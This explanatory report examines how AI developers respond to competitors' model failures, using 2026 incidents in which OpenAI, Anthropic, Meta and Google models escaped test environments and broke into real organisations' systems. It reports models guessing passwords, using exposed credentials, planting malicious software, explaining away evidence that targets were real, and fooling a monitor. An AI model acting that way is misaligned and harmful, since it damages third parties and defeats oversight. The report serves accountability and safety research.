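# What public records show about whether AI developers re-test their models after a competitor's model fails

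## What counts as a re-test, and which records outsiders can see

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of other companies train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These developers train on similar kinds of data and shape their models' behaviour with similar methods, so a fault found in one company's model may also exist in a competitor's. The competitor then has a good reason to check its own models, but it is often hard to find out whether it did.

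A *peer failure* is a publicly known fault or incident in another developer's model, training or testing. After one, a developer may publish nothing about it, or only a line about taking safety seriously. To tell whether that developer checked its own models, outsiders need to know what counts as a check and which documents would contain evidence of one.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

A case from summer 2026 helps to separate them because one developer described its response to a competitor's failure in unusual detail. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded in several ways over the next two months.

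A developer has to learn of a competitor's failure before it can re-test in response, but learning of it is a separate step and doesn't commit the developer to anything. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage AI risks. One question is whether the company uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks, and Anthropic answered "Yes". That answer is evidence of a general habit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic checked a particular model for a particular fault.

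A look-back review is a search of stored logs for past cases of the same fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have had no access to it. The search found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic did not need to run any model again to find them.

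A re-test is a new test that a developer runs on its own model to see whether it has the same fault as a competitor's model. Anthropic reported one in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could complete its task only by attacking a simulated Hugging Face. None of the production models it tested attacked it, so this was a clean result, meaning a check that found no sign of the fault.

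Anthropic responded to the peer's failure by searching its logs, where it found break-ins, and by running a re-test, where it found none. These findings are compatible because logs record what models did in whatever situations they happened to meet, while a re-test puts them in a situation similar to the peer's. Reporting only one of the findings would be defensible but misleading. The clean re-test result is also limited, because Anthropic deliberately kept the exploits simple and was cautious about how far behaviour in a simulation carries over to the real world.

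Adding a new test to the next model's pre-release testing is different from re-testing a model already in use. Anthropic has made the Hugging Face scenario a standard part of its pre-release testing, which will produce evidence about future models. Another developer could add the same test for its next model without ever running it on the model its customers already use.

Finally, a developer can make a fix, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet or adding a monitor, without ever testing whether its model had the fault. Anthropic hardened its test environments alongside its other work, and that step would have made sense however its models had behaved. A fix may be a precaution, though outsiders tend to read it as an admission that the developer found something.

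*Peer response* means any re-test, look-back review or change that a developer carries out because of a peer failure. The term is useful when the record is too vague to show which of these took place.

### The records and their blind spots

Seven kinds of record can carry a trace of a peer response. People write them for different purposes, and mostly not for this one.

| Record | Who writes it, and why | When it appears | What it tends to omit |
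|---|---|---|---|
| System card (also model card or model report) | The developer, to report a model's tests and risks | With a new model | Checks on older models; the reason for adding a test |
| Changelog | The developer's product staff, to tell users what is different | At or after a change | Checks that led to no change |
| Official statement | The developer, to explain an incident or a decision | Days to months after the event | Findings still in doubt; details the developer prefers to keep private |
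| Informal staff statement | An employee, on social media or a podcast, often in reply to critics | Within hours, or by chance much later | Model versions, numbers, and whether the company agrees |
| Leak | An insider, usually through a journalist | Unpredictably | Context, and documents that point the other way |
| Court or regulatory document | Lawyers or compliance staff, to meet a demand or a duty | Often months or years later, if it becomes public at all | Whatever the question did not cover |
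| Evaluator's report | An outside tester, to assess a model or an incident | On the tester's schedule, sometimes after the developer's review | Whatever the tester had no access to; redacted passages |

A developer can publish an official statement quickly, but it may need correcting later. Anthropic published its account nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and had to add a fourth incident in September, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts (the stored records of individual runs). An evaluator's report can become public at a time the developer did not choose. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged the incident.

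Changelogs look like the most promising place to search because they carry dates and list changes, but they may leave a lot out. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how fully developers reported changes to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and compared the material changes with what each developer said it had changed. Developers failed to identify 64% of material changes under a strict standard, which required their account to convey both what changed and in which direction, and 30% under a lenient one, which accepted a mention of the commitment or its general class. Weakened or removed commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

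A safety framework is a policy document, so these percentages don't transfer to changelogs for models. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded independently. The direction of the gap still suggests that a developer's list of changes may be incomplete. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, with changed text and no new identifier, so a researcher who wants to compare records from before and after a competitor's model fails needs saved, dated copies.

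### Why a release card rarely shows a check on a model already in use

System cards are a poor place to look for a re-test, although they are the longest and most technical of these records and researchers turn to them first. In an early policy statement, *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic promised a card with every future model release. The release therefore determines when a card appears and which model it covers.

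Suppose a competitor's model fails in March, and a developer tests its current model in April and releases a successor in July. The July card is about the successor, so if the April test was clean, the developer has little reason to mention it. If the test found the fault and the developer trained it out, the July card will report a good score for the new model, and a reader cannot tell whether the old one ever had the problem. If the developer releases nothing for a year, no card will appear during that time.

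There are exceptions, because developers often use older models as a baseline. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included results for Claude Opus 5 on one of the faults behind the summer's incidents, a tendency to explain away evidence that a target was real. These comparison columns are worth searching for older models' scores, although the developer rarely explains why it ran the test.

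Anthropic has in effect conceded that system cards have limits. It published its July, August and September accounts as separate statements, and in September it said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour beyond its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. It also issues risk reports on a calendar schedule, which can at least cover what happened between releases. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the August 2026 edition, including a section on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

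### How complete the documents are

Model cards have gaps even in what they report about their own models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three authors had helped write. The version they used has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, covering details such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the human scores for comparison. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

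Even with the best reporting from all three cards pooled, the developers fully met 8 of 23 criteria and at least partly met 16. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. The best-reported single test in the Claude 4 card met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19.

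One of their examples shows how an omission can falsely reassure readers. OpenAI's card gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, using a version with one correct option per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, which requires picking every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of the card would have concluded that the two models were equally capable at this task. A report of a re-test could mislead in the same way. A statement such as "we tested for this and found no problem" means little unless the reader knows which version of the test the developer ran and how hard it tried to find the problem.

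Three cards are a small sample covering a single kind of risk, and the authors picked them partly because they were among the most detailed available. The authors also had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The checklist has no item for what prompted a test, so a developer could satisfy every criterion without disclosing whether a competitor's failure had played any part.

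*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers far more companies in much less detail. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of a model in use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36.

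The fall from 2024 is less clear because the team rewrote the indicators and added new companies. The differences between companies are a more reliable finding. Wan and colleagues attribute them to how much each company cares about transparency, and see little sign of a common pressure on all of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. If such a company publishes nothing after a competitor's model fails, that is its normal behaviour, so its silence is weak evidence that it did not re-test.

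None of the 100 indicators concerns checks that follow another company's failure. Some cover related subjects, including major security incidents, misuse incidents and whether a model has a public changelog.

The index gives points for disclosure, so a developer can score zero for work it has actually done. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which lists Google's individual scores, shows that Google described several ways it filters its training data, including removing duplicates and screening for safety, but got no point because a reader could not tell whether the list was complete. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), an audit of public cards for 14 image and video generators, states that missing documentation does not prove a lack of safeguards. Some widely used generators in that audit, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no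 public card.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a complete report as evidence of a thorough test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for summarising test reports, warns that a high completeness score reflects good paperwork and may be a poor guide to how thorough the test was. Some of the relevant facts exist only in internal process records, very likely including the reason for running a test.

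The 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still relied on its result. A newer review, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, is less precise but more relevant. It examined more than 150 documents about 13 organisations and found moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations among the leading organisations, and limited progress among the rest. It also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. A developer may therefore have told a government about a check that the public cannot see.

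### Four questions for every case

Given records like these, "did they re-test?" is too blunt a question. It works better to ask four narrower ones:

1. Is a trigger stated? That is, does the developer name the peer failure that caused the check?
2. What exactly did the developer check: which models or logs, and under what conditions?
3. What did it find?
4. Has anyone outside the company confirmed it?

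Each answer gets one of three grades. It is *shown* if a public record states it specifically enough that someone with access could prove it wrong. The developer's own word is enough for the first three questions, because the fourth asks whether to believe it. An answer is *suggested* if the record fits it but fits other explanations about as well. Otherwise it is *not shown*. That grade describes only the public record on a given date, not what happened inside the company.

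Anthropic's statement of July 30, 2026 shows the first three answers for a look-back review. It names OpenAI's disclosure as the trigger, gives the number of runs searched and describes three incidents. It does not show outside confirmation, because Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The "Yes" on the OECD questionnaire shows none of the four answers.

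Most records fall somewhere between these two. For example, a new system card may include a test that closely resembles a competitor's recent failure but not mention the competitor. This suggests that the failure prompted the test but doesn't establish it, because the developer may have planned the test long before. The card shows what the developer checked and found for the new model, but not for the model customers were using when the competitor's model failed.

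## Anthropic's review of its own tests after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the best publicly documented case of an AI developer responding to a competitor's model failure. The company published three main accounts in six weeks, and the later ones corrected the earlier ones. They show what a careful search found, what it missed at first, and how the company's explanation changed.

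### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's first report

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been running an internal test of hacking ability on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and had reduced their usual refusals so that the test would measure what they could do. The models broke out and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

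Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, on Thursday, July 23. The same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved, and tried to contact the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, but reached only two. Anthropic published its report on July 30.

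The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs in the review, and four of the six affected the same organisation. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

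The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic admitted on August 31 that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The evidence had therefore been in its logs unnoticed for about three months, and would probably have gone unnoticed for longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

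The review also succeeded because Anthropic looked for more than models breaking out of sealed environments. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that people had left open by mistake. If Anthropic had searched only for breakouts, it could have truthfully reported none. Retellings can easily lose this difference. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that Claude had not "escaped".

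One of Anthropic's checks was closer to OpenAI's case. Anthropic said in a footnote that it had carefully audited its runs of two public hacking benchmarks because OpenAI's incident had occurred during a test on one of them, CyberGym. OpenAI called the benchmark ExploitGym. Axios described CyberGym as the project behind ExploitGym, which may explain the mismatch, but it is unclear whether the audit covered the same test that OpenAI's models were taking. Anthropic did not report this audit's findings separately.

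Anthropic also encouraged other AI developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta and Google had incidents of their own that summer.

### Why the first search missed an incident

The July report undercounted the incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's planned review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

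Anthropic said it relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent decides where and how to look, so it may not apply the same procedure to every record. Anthropic did not explain exactly how the search missed these transcripts, but its wording suggests that the error occurred when runs were selected for review, because the overlooked runs were not among the 141,006 in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. Readers could not have detected the omission from that total, which counted only the runs the search had covered.

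Anthropic found the gap while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, so METR's involvement improved the public record before METR had published anything about these incidents. Anthropic's post of August 31 mentioned only the three incidents from July, although the company had already found the overlooked transcripts. It may still have been examining them. Anyone relying on Anthropic's official statements had the wrong count for almost six weeks.

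### The wider scan, and how to read a report of "nothing found"

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity.

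This is much better evidence than the July search. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check of a scan, though four is a small number. A scan with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With a 50% chance, it would do so about 6% of the time. The result is therefore evidence that the scan isn't very poor, but it could still miss one incident in five. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it ran the scan, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar case.

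The scan covered many of the tests unrelated to hacking, but Anthropic did not claim to have covered all of them, and no search can cover logs that a company never stored. A developer's own search may also miss what happens when somebody else runs its model. For example, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs. Anthropic did not count this among its four incidents.

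The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out less severe cases. OpenAI used similar wording in an update on July 28, when it reported that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face break-in. In the same update, it disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during that incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

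An AI model that reads transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which was separate from the scan, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated and the activity was permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the inputs, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider scan did catch this incident, but its second stage also relied on Claude's judgement and could have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

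On August 31, Anthropic reported that it had searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the software it uses to isolate a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access. It also found configuration errors that models had made use of, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. All four known incidents occurred in environments that Irregular had built, so this result does not indicate how many more incidents of that kind there might have been.

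METR published a shorter statement about its own tests on the same day. METR (2026) reported that an "initial scan" of its evaluations had found no evidence so far of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller update. It made clear that the finding was provisional, but it did not give the number of transcripts or the search method, so a reader cannot judge how likely the scan was to find any incident that had occurred.

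A developer that reports finding nothing should therefore state which records it holds, which it searched and how, whether the search found cases it already knew about, and how serious a case had to be to count. Anthropic's September account comes close to this standard, at a cost few companies could afford. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows of one, which means a developer that doesn't search may have nothing to report.

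### Testing the models again in simulations

Anthropic built three sets of simulated scenarios to see how its newer models would behave in similar situations. It used an automated auditor that creates a fake environment around the model and reacts to what the model does.

Only the simulated attack on Hugging Face is strictly a re-test. Anthropic also ran that scenario on a model it expected to do badly, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward-hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. That model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore provoke an attack from a model inclined to make one, which makes the production models' clean result more informative. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing details of the incident, and without them it would have had much less to build a simulation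 from.

The other two sets of scenarios mainly imitate Anthropic's own incidents and the one at the UK institute, so they follow up on the search more than they check for a failure seen in a competitor's model. In the capture-the-flag scenarios, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the sandbox scenarios, which covered ordinary programming work, a model could not finish its task without probing or crossing a boundary.

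| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag runs | Attempted escape in sandbox runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave better than Mythos 5, and the figures support that. The two newer models look worse when compared with other models, however. In the capture-the-flag runs, both had higher rates than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic also described Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher. Readers can make these comparisons only because Anthropic published results for every model it tested.

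Anthropic warned against using the figures to rank its models precisely, because the figures depend on details of how the auditor works. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The company also does not know how often real users create the conditions that lead to these actions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission.

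The review's most serious caveat is that in every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the belief, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. It is therefore hard to know whether the same model would hold back if the targets were real.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute were less willing to excuse the behaviour on these grounds. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of the institute's incident. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is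 in one. On that view, rates of around 30% for the newer models are a real problem and can't be explained by the test design alone.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If they behaved well because they suspected a test of their conduct, the fall from 82% to about 30% overstates the improvement. In Anthropic's own capture-the-flag runs, however, models that concluded they were in a simulation seemed more likely to do harm, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5. Awareness of a test could therefore raise or lower the rates, depending on whether a model takes it as a reason to behave well or as permission to misbehave.

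### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' tendencies. It argued that Claude had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access and so had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems it met were simulated. By August 31, the company blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

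In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation more explicitly. It now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

Anthropic had changed its view after experiments on the stored transcripts. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model's reasoning had clearly treated them that way for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but had mostly explained it away or ignored it. Researchers also added stronger signs that the target was real and re-ran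 the model from the point where it was about to commit to an attack. It then acknowledged much more often that the target might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

Anthropic had reported in July that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. That reason also weakened when researchers re-ran the model from that point many times, because it backed off within ten further actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in some of the other runs, but the outcome reported in July may have been lucky.

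Anthropic still holds part of its operational explanation, believing the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the episode is a reason to trust a developer's early findings more than its early explanations. The dates and the three original incidents in the July report remained accurate, while Anthropic revised its account of why the models acted as they did in less than six weeks. On September 10, it also corrected smaller factual errors in its September report, published the day before, which had overstated how long a malicious software package stayed online and how many neighbouring systems the research model had entered.

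Anthropic disclosed that, while training Mythos 5, it had tried exercises that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and it is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake. A company seeking only to protect its reputation would have had little reason to publish this, so the admission makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, though it doesn't guarantee that the account is complete.

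### The four questions, and METR's missing report

| Question | Search of stored transcripts | Simulated Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is a trigger stated? | Shown: OpenAI's disclosure | Shown: OpenAI's incident |
| What did Anthropic check? | Shown: 141,006 runs, later about 481 million transcripts | Shown: eight production models |
| What did it find? | Shown: four incidents, and no others as severe | Shown: no attacks |
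| Has anyone outside confirmed it? | Not shown | Not shown |

Anthropic began looking for a similar problem in its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement, and no other cause fits the timing as well. Its July report named OpenAI as the trigger, and Anthropic repeated the explanation on August 31. Anthropic had something to gain from this explanation, because the report went on to list ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that Anthropic had found its own through a proactive review.

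Outside confirmation of Anthropic's account of the four incidents depends mainly on METR. Anthropic was in talks with METR on July 30, was still planning the work on August 31, and announced a signed agreement on September 9. The agreement lets METR examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended. If the work began around the time of the announcement, the first eight weeks ended in early November. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings or publicly confirmed any part of Anthropic's account.

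METR has published other work that is easy to mistake for this investigation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), released on August 26, concerns OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face break-in. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic also gave METR staff employee-level access in October, as Abdullahi (2026) described in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, but that access is not a published finding about the incidents either.

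The other outside evidence is partial. Irregular, which built the test environments and so has a stake in the outcome, told Axios that its own investigation was continuing. It praised Anthropic's transparency but did not confirm any figures. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check its description of that case. The UK institute's experiments support the claim that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this kind of reasoning, though they concern a different incident. No one outside the company has publicly checked the scan of 481 million transcripts, and that scan is the only evidence that there was no fifth incident of the same severity.

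## Meta and Google in the same summer: incidents made public through the press

Models from Meta and Google also broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, and the public learned of both cases from journalists. Irregular, the contractor responsible for the environments in Anthropic's four incidents, also ran these tests, and one of OpenAI's models escaped an Irregular environment too. The four developers' cases share a cause, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of how each company and the public learned of the incidents.

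### The fault in Irregular's tests

Irregular, the contractor, gave its fullest account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post dated August 14, 2026. The post focuses on one test, which measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular invented a company, simulated its network, and gave the model the company's name and the target's internal addresses. But the invented name matched a real domain, and the test environment had a working internet connection. In most runs the model attacked the simulated company. In a handful, usually after hundreds of steps, it attacked the real domain.

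Irregular put the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is consistent with this. Irregular also said the real site lacked several common security measures, which made it easy for most frontier models to exploit. If that is right, the risk depended little on how any one developer trained its models, and any client whose models took this test often enough could have had an incident.

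The companies disagree about why the internet connection was there. In a post on August 4, OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration, while Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations. Irregular's post fits this version fairly well, since it defends controlled internet access as sometimes essential to a realistic test. The cause matters to a developer deciding what to check, because a wrong setting might affect one environment, while a disagreement about when models may go online could affect every test the two companies had run together.

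In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that a single misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem, which is much less alarming than four companies losing control of four models. That is a fair correction to some of the coverage. But the shared fault only explains how the models reached the internet, and they behaved differently once there. Google reported that Gemini stopped when it realised it had entered real companies' systems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public repository. By the time Constantin wrote, Anthropic had abandoned the view that the test set-up was mostly to blame. Each developer therefore still had something to learn from testing its own model.

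### When each developer knew, and when the public did

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July, ending July 13 | By July 21 | July 16 (the break-in); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's post, then OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic's report |
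| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic's report |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unknown | July 29 | August 4 | OpenAI's post |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Unknown | Probably late July | August 5 | Press report, then Meta's confirmation |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | Late July, according to Irregular | September 18 | Press report, then Google's confirmation |

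The dates for Hugging Face come from *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026), software developer Simon Willison's running log of these incidents.

The technology news site The Information broke the story of the Meta incident, citing people familiar with the matter, before Meta confirmed it on Wednesday, August 5. Willison credits the site with the scoop, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cited its report that Wednesday in a story about Meta's confirmation. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates The Information's report to Thursday, August 6, which cannot be right because Reuters had cited it the day before.

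Constantin dates all the Irregular incidents to May. Google's did happen in May, but Anthropic's began in January, so Constantin's date is not reliable for Meta or OpenAI. Neither company appears to have published a date.

Irregular's spokesperson said in September that the company had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. Only OpenAI has given the exact date it was notified, July 29. Anthropic instead notified Irregular, its contractor, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the time. Irregular later wrote that it had reviewed all the relevant logs after working on the issue with one of its customers. It didn't name the customer, but the dates suggest it was Anthropic.

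This suggests that OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to search its own logs and, within eight days of the disclosure, to tell OpenAI about a further incident that OpenAI had not mentioned before. Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents in the same way. If so, Anthropic's look-back review exposed incidents at three of its competitors.

Anthropic published seven days after its first finding, and OpenAI published six days after its notice. Meta confirmed its case roughly a week after it probably heard from Irregular, although nobody outside the company knows whether it would have confirmed the case without the leak. Google's incidents stayed out of public view for about seven weeks.

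### What the press reports added

Meta told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, much as other companies' models had done. The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and one of them said it had changed the third party's internal systems. The statement that Reuters quoted confirmed neither point. The second is important because changing a company's systems is more serious than getting into them.

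OpenAI's post also doesn't say which models were in Irregular's test, and no leak has identified them. The post refers only to "OpenAI models", although it names GPT-5.6 Sol when describing the UK AI Security Institute's tests. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests and attributes this to the developers' disclosures. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been the model, but OpenAI's post doesn't establish that.

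Almost everything public about Google's incident came from the press. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on September 18, and Google confirmed it the same day. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and in two others it found credentials in a public repository and used them. Willison presumes the Journal had a tip, but it is not known who told the newspaper, or whether that person worked for Google, Irregular or one of the companies that Gemini entered.

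Both stories were right on the central fact, and both companies confirmed it almost at once. The main strength of a leak as evidence is that it can reveal something a company has decided to keep private, and the company's reply then gives outsiders a statement they can hold it to. But the reply may cover less than the story. Readers who see a headline saying that Meta confirmed the report could easily assume that it also confirmed the changes to the victim's systems.

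Leaks are much less useful for finding out whether a developer checked its models. Sources and journalists have obvious reasons to publicize a break-in, but hardly anyone would leak that a company had searched its logs and found nothing. A developer that no one has leaked about may therefore have searched thoroughly or not at all.

### Google's reasons for not publishing

Google did not dispute that it had known about the incidents. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, explained the decision not to publish by saying that "the model acted appropriately", according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). In the Journal's report, which Willison quotes, Google's reasoning was that Gemini had caused the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real. The Straits Times' *Gemini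 hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

Google told the companies, which was the most urgent step. Its reason for telling nobody else is less convincing. Gemini stopped only after it had gained access, in one case by guessing passwords. Even if Gemini had behaved faultlessly, the incidents would have shown that a widely used contractor's tests were connected to the internet when at least some of its clients believed they were not. Other developers and contractors could have used that information, though much of it was public by August through Anthropic and OpenAI, which reduces the harm from Google's silence.

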